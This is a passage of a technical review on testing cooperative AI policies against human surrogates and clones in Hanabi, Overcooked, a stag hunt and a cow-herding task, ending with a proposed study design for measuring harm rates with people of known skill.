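- **Playing with clones.** One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies, so the proxies still understood its conventions. A policy trained from the same clone without the penalty didn't. It averaged 3.99 with its own copies and only 6.93 with two proxies, although it was also still a poor player.
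- **Habits.** People in two-player games gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the proxies on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.
- **Individual moves.** In one game that the researchers examined move by move, the proxies followed the conventions 88% of the time. Three of the eight mistakes were the same player failing to play the same card.

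These checks cover the first two standards well, at least for two-player games. They compare the proxies with recordings of human play, or with clones trained on those recordings, but never with people playing live. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate validation requires people to play with the proxies, and they leave this to future work.

### What the leaderboard measures

The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so nobody can train a policy against them. Competitors register in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The interface gives their policy only the information a Hanabi player would have. The mean and median scores go on a public leaderboard. An optional second test measures how well a policy predicts human moves. Competitors also get 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, and use about 1,000 of each for training and the rest for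 validation.

This is a better safeguard than the usual held-out clone, which its builders can test against as often as they like. The first results are below, where a lower prediction loss is better.

| Method | Score, two players | Score, three players | Prediction loss, two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | – | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
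| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
| Human-regularised training | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, rules only | 5.43 | 14.38 | – |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 | 0.54 |

Off-belief learning trains a policy to play well without assuming any shared conventions, and other-play stops separately trained policies from learning equivalent but incompatible ones. Neither method uses human data. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games in each setting.

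How accurately an agent predicts human moves is evidently a poor guide to how well it plays in a team. The clone trained on the released games predicted human moves better than any other entry but had the lowest score. Its median score was zero, so it lost all its lives in at least half of its games. The best response to that clone predicted human moves very poorly but had the second-highest score in two-player games.

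A best response to a clone of the whole dataset, which competitors can't use, scored 22.59 with the two-player proxies, almost as much as the proxies themselves score. This policy may have learned to play well with people, but it may also have learned quirks that the clones and proxies share, because the proxies were developed from clones of the same games.

### What near-perfect games leave out

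The released two-player games average 23.37 points out of 25, and none scores below 13. In Hu and colleagues' study, beginners paired with human experts averaged 9.12, which is lower than the score of any released game.

The released games also look better than the collection they came from. Their average score is 0.28 points higher than that of the full two-player dataset, which is more than five times the standard error for a random sample of that size. The shortest released game lasts 52 turns, compared with two in the full dataset. Some kind of filter, rather than luck, probably explains these differences.

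Even in the full dataset, the lowest scores are 1 with two players and 2 with three, so it contains no game in which a team lost all three lives. It is unlikely that people avoided this in all 147,621 games, and more likely that such games were never collected. If so, the proxies learned from data that omit people's worst failures.

In a separate experiment, Dizdarević and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and ran 5,000 two-player games with each resulting policy and its copy. The results show why the missing games matter:

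| $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

Between $\lambda = 0.20$ and $\lambda = 0.70$, the share of human moves predicted rises by only 3.4 percentage points, but the number of lost games goes from 0 to 113. If a lost game stood for an injury, the policy at $\lambda = 0.20$ would look perfectly safe, while the one at $\lambda = 0.70$ would injure someone in 2.3% of games. The small difference in prediction accuracy gives little basis for choosing between them, and the recordings can't be used to determine which loss rate is right because they include no lost games, so the choice of $\lambda$ in effect sets the loss rate.

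The formula explains why this happens. Suppose the clone makes some blunder 1% of the time, and training cuts that to 0.01%. The divergence is about 0.04, much less than for reversing a habit the clone follows 80% of the time. Human-regularised training therefore preserves common habits but can remove rare mistakes with little penalty. This is useful for building a good player, but a safety test often needs to reproduce those mistakes.

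The challenge tests a policy with competent players who know one set of conventions. A low score might mean that the policy doesn't know those conventions, and a high score is little evidence of how it would do with beginners. Raising $\lambda$ wouldn't make the surrogate play like a beginner, because the extra lost games come from a clone that breaks down in unfamiliar situations. A test with weak teammates would need recordings of weak players, including the games they lost, and a leaderboard that reports the share of lost games at each level of skill.

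### Clones that stand still

The cloned Overcooked players have been checked less thoroughly than the Hanabi proxies, though many more researchers rely on them. These clones often stand still. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* attributes this to the recordings made by Carroll and colleagues, in which 58% of actions are "do nothing". The paper suggests that the game ran too fast for people to react at every step.

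How often a clone moves depends heavily on how it chooses its actions. Suppose several clones learn from the same people, who wait with a probability of 58% in every situation. A clone that draws its actions at random from the learned probabilities moves on 42% of steps, as the people do. One that always takes the most probable action never moves. Some researchers remove waiting from the options, and their clone then moves on every step, 2.4 times as often as a person. In practice the probabilities vary with the situation, so the differences are less extreme.

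The 2024 paper removed waiting and kept Carroll and colleagues' rule for freeing stuck clones, following an earlier method. Papers that report scores with "the human proxy" may therefore have used partners that behave quite differently. The paper also notes that versions of the game differ, for instance in whether a cook can start a soup before all the ingredients are in.

The held-out clones also represent very few people. Zhang and colleagues, who also tested their Overcooked policies with 73 people, built each held-out clone from five recorded two-player games, and so from at most ten people. For Forced Coordination, the kitchen where neither cook can work alone, they used three games, and so at most six people. Splitting so few people into beginners and experts would leave very little data for cloning either group.

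### When the proxy and the people disagree

A policy trained with one clone has an advantage when it is paired with another made in the same way. Liang and colleagues thought this advantage so misleading that they used real people, not a held-out clone, to evaluate their methods trained on human data. Their best method trains with generated teammates adjusted to human games. In their appendix, it had little advantage over the policy trained with a clone when each was paired with the held-out clone, but with people in Counter Circuit it led by 70%.

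In the tomato kitchen, the same two policies did not differ significantly with people. The proxy test was therefore seriously wrong in one kitchen and roughly right in the other, and nothing in the proxy scores showed which was which. The proxy did better at comparing policies trained only with artificial partners, correctly showing that replacing a population with a generative model of that population helps. None of those policies had trained with a human clone, so none had a special advantage with the proxy.

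People's opinions can produce yet another ranking. In the tomato kitchen, a policy trained with a generative model of human games scored somewhat less than the one trained with a simple clone, yet participants rated the first more favourably. Liang and colleagues point out that people can make up for a poor partner by doing the work themselves, which keeps the score up but annoys them. *CooT* measured preference directly by having participants drag pictures of the agents into order from best to worst after each round. Surrogates have no opinions, so tests with them can rank policies only by what happens in the game.

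### People who learn during the test

Participants in Liang and colleagues' study scored higher as they played more rounds. Many were new to Overcooked, and 18% described themselves as new to video games. They played with the policies in random order, so practice didn't favour any policy on average. But practice makes "the score with a beginner" hard to define, because someone may be a beginner in the first round and a fair player by the ninth.

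The problem is worse when measuring harm. Suppose a policy hits a new partner on 10% of opportunities in the first round, and the rate halves each round as the person learns to keep clear. The average over nine rounds is 2.2%. A surrogate that matches this average would give the correct rate for the whole session but less than a quarter of the true rate for the first round. A surrogate cloned from first rounds would give the correct first-round rate but overstate the danger to experienced partners.

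Learning can also change how policies compare. People's workarounds may have narrowed the gap between policies in Carroll and colleagues' study, but in Liang and colleagues' Counter Circuit test the gap was larger with people than with the proxy. A tester therefore can't correct surrogate results by always shrinking or always enlarging the differences between policies.

A surrogate with fixed parameters can still respond to its partner. The Hanabi proxies retain information about the game so far, so they can adjust to a partner who seems to follow other conventions. But they don't carry that information into the next game, and they can respond only in ways they learned in training. A person might work out by the next day what the policy was doing.

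Policies that adapt to their partners add a further difficulty. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* describes a policy that uses its partner's moves to estimate how rational the partner is, assuming that the partner doesn't adapt. In the paper's example, the policy and its partner repeatedly choose between two actions. They earn 4 points each if both choose the first and 2 each if both choose the second. If only the policy chooses the first, they earn nothing, and if only the partner does, they earn 1 each.

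The policy begins with the first action. The partner always copies the policy's last move, but begins with the second action. The policy treats this as irrational play and switches to the second action. The partner then copies it, and they stay there, earning 2 points a round when they could have earned 4. The policy gradually comes to rate the partner as highly rational. Testing with a surrogate that never copies the policy would not reveal this problem.

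### Newer stand-ins

Language models could avoid the need for recordings, since a researcher can describe the situation and ask for a move. Justus and Baber (2025) tried this in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* with a hunting game on a grid of 25 squares. Two hunters earn 5 points each if they catch a stag together, and a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 point whatever the other does. The models received four distances, from each hunter to the stag and to the nearest hare, and had to answer "Stag" or "Hare". The researchers compared the answers in 15 layouts with earlier choices by two judges trained in game theory and 30 participants with little experience of it.

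They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two people agree on 80% of choices and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. Two large models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, had kappas of 0.60 and 0.58 with the judges. The participants' kappa with the judges was 0.07.

Justus and Baber take this as support for using language models as human proxies. It supports using them as proxies for experts, but it is evidence against using them as proxies for ordinary players. Llama agreed with the judges about 80% of the time, while participants did so about 53% of the time, according to the published counts. With two options per choice, these rates mean that Llama and a participant compared with the same judge can agree with each other on at most 73% of choices. If their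 disagreements with the judge are unrelated, they agree on about 52%, barely above chance. The paper doesn't report how often the model and participants agreed, and lists that comparison as future work. Newer models may well agree with the judges even more, which would make them worse stand-ins for these participants.

The researchers could change the models' choices by adding a sentence such as "You are risk averse" to the prompt. This is an easy way to get teammates with different preferences, but a more cautious teammate isn't necessarily a less skilled one. They also had the models move through the grid and compared their paths with those of ten people. Some paths looked very similar, but the researchers compared them by eye, and a grid this small has few sensible routes.

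An explicit behaviour model did better in a task with real human partners. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, manuscript dated November 2026) reports an experiment in which students herded virtual cows with an artificial partner. The cows stand in a field and run from any herder who comes within ten metres, and the team has to drive three, four or five of them into a circle as quickly as possible.

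The study compared three types of partner. All moved in the same way and differed only in how they chose the next cow:

- The rule-based partner used rules drawn from human play. It mostly picks the cow at the smallest angle from its own position, as measured from the centre of the circle, and leaves cows near the other herder alone. In earlier work, a version of these rules for one herder had predicted the order in which people chose cows in about 79% of trials.
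- The surrogate-trained partner learned by reinforcement learning beside the rule-based one, which served as the human surrogate.
- The self-play partner learned with other learning agents.

Each of the 62 students worked with one type of partner, 22 with the rule-based one and 20 with each of the others. They completed 24 trials, of which the first six were practice and not analysed. The researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely each herder's choices and paths matched those of people who had done the same trials in human pairs.

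The rule-based partner was the most human-like. Its paths scored 0.069 higher than those of the surrogate-trained partner and 0.118 higher than those of the self-play partner. With five cows, the partners' choices ranked in the same order, with gaps of 0.029 and 0.060. With three or four cows, the choices of the two learned partners did not differ significantly. Training with a surrogate therefore made a policy somewhat more human-like, but still less human-like than the surrogate itself. That result partly follows from the design, since the surrogate's rules came from human herding.

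The students' own behaviour is more informative about surrogates. Whichever partner they had, their paths were about equally close to those of human pairs. Their choices differed only with five cows, where students with the rule-based partner scored 0.052 higher than those with the surrogate-trained one ($p = 0.042$). Students with the self-play partner did not differ significantly from either group. A more human-like partner did not reliably lead people to act as they do with other people. bin Kamruddin and colleagues speculate that some students saw the surrogate-trained partner as highly capable and left the choice of cow to it.

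If people herd in much the same way beside any partner, a clone of human pairs could stand in for them. The similar scores don't quite show that they do, since two groups can differ from human pairs by the same amount in different ways. Herders also have little reason to get in each other's way in an open field with at most five cows. The main results measure similarity to human pairs rather than speed or escaped cows, and an unfamiliar partner would probably have caused the most trouble in the six practice trials.

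### A study that would check harm rates

None of these studies compares harm with surrogates to harm with people of known skill. A simulated battle such as TanksWorld would suit that comparison, because its hits are easy to count and injure nobody. The study could work as follows:

1. **Measure skill first.** Every participant plays several battles with the same scripted teammate, which takes no further part. The researchers divide people into four skill bands by score and keep the lowest scorers.
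2. **Separate the people.** Half of each band supplies recordings, including battles that go badly. The researchers build surrogates for each band from these recordings. The other half takes part only in the final test.
3. **Choose policies that should differ.** One trains by self-play, one with the expert surrogates, one with the novice surrogates and one with a limit on harm for every band. Comparing the second and third would show how much of the harm to real novices comes from a mismatch, as in the earlier calculation.
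4. **Publish predictions.** Before the final test, the researchers run the surrogates with each policy and publish the expected number of hits per chance to fire, for all 16 combinations of policy and band.
5. **Test with people.** Each person in the second half plays with all four policies. Within each band, every policy comes first for a quarter of the people. The battles include awkward situations, such as a teammate stuck in a gap, so that hits are common enough to count.
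6. **Compare.** The surrogates pass in a band if they put the policies in the right order and each predicted harm rate is within a margin fixed in advance, such as three percentage points.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a similar order of play with Hanabi players. Each of the 94 participants played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one, in one of four orders. It would be worth including games between people in a safety study too, because they would show how often human teammates hit each other. Participants could also rank the policies at the end, which would show whether they notice which one endangers them.

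The number of people needed depends on how common harm is. Measuring a rate of 10% to within three points, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 independent chances to fire. Chances involving the same person aren't independent, because someone who drives carelessly during one is more likely to do so during the others. If each person provides 20 chances with each policy, and the correlation between one person's chances is 0.1, the researchers need 2.9 times as many chances. That requires 56 people per band, or 224 for the final test. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.3 points would take more than 600 people per band, which is why the awkward situations are necessary.

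First meetings are harder to measure because only 14 of the 56 people in a band meet a given policy before any other, so the margin of error for that group is about six points instead of three. Recruiting more novices would reduce the margin where precision matters most. If the surrogates then matched people in later rounds but not in the first, testers could use them to predict harm to experienced teammates but would still need real beginners to measure harm in first meetings.
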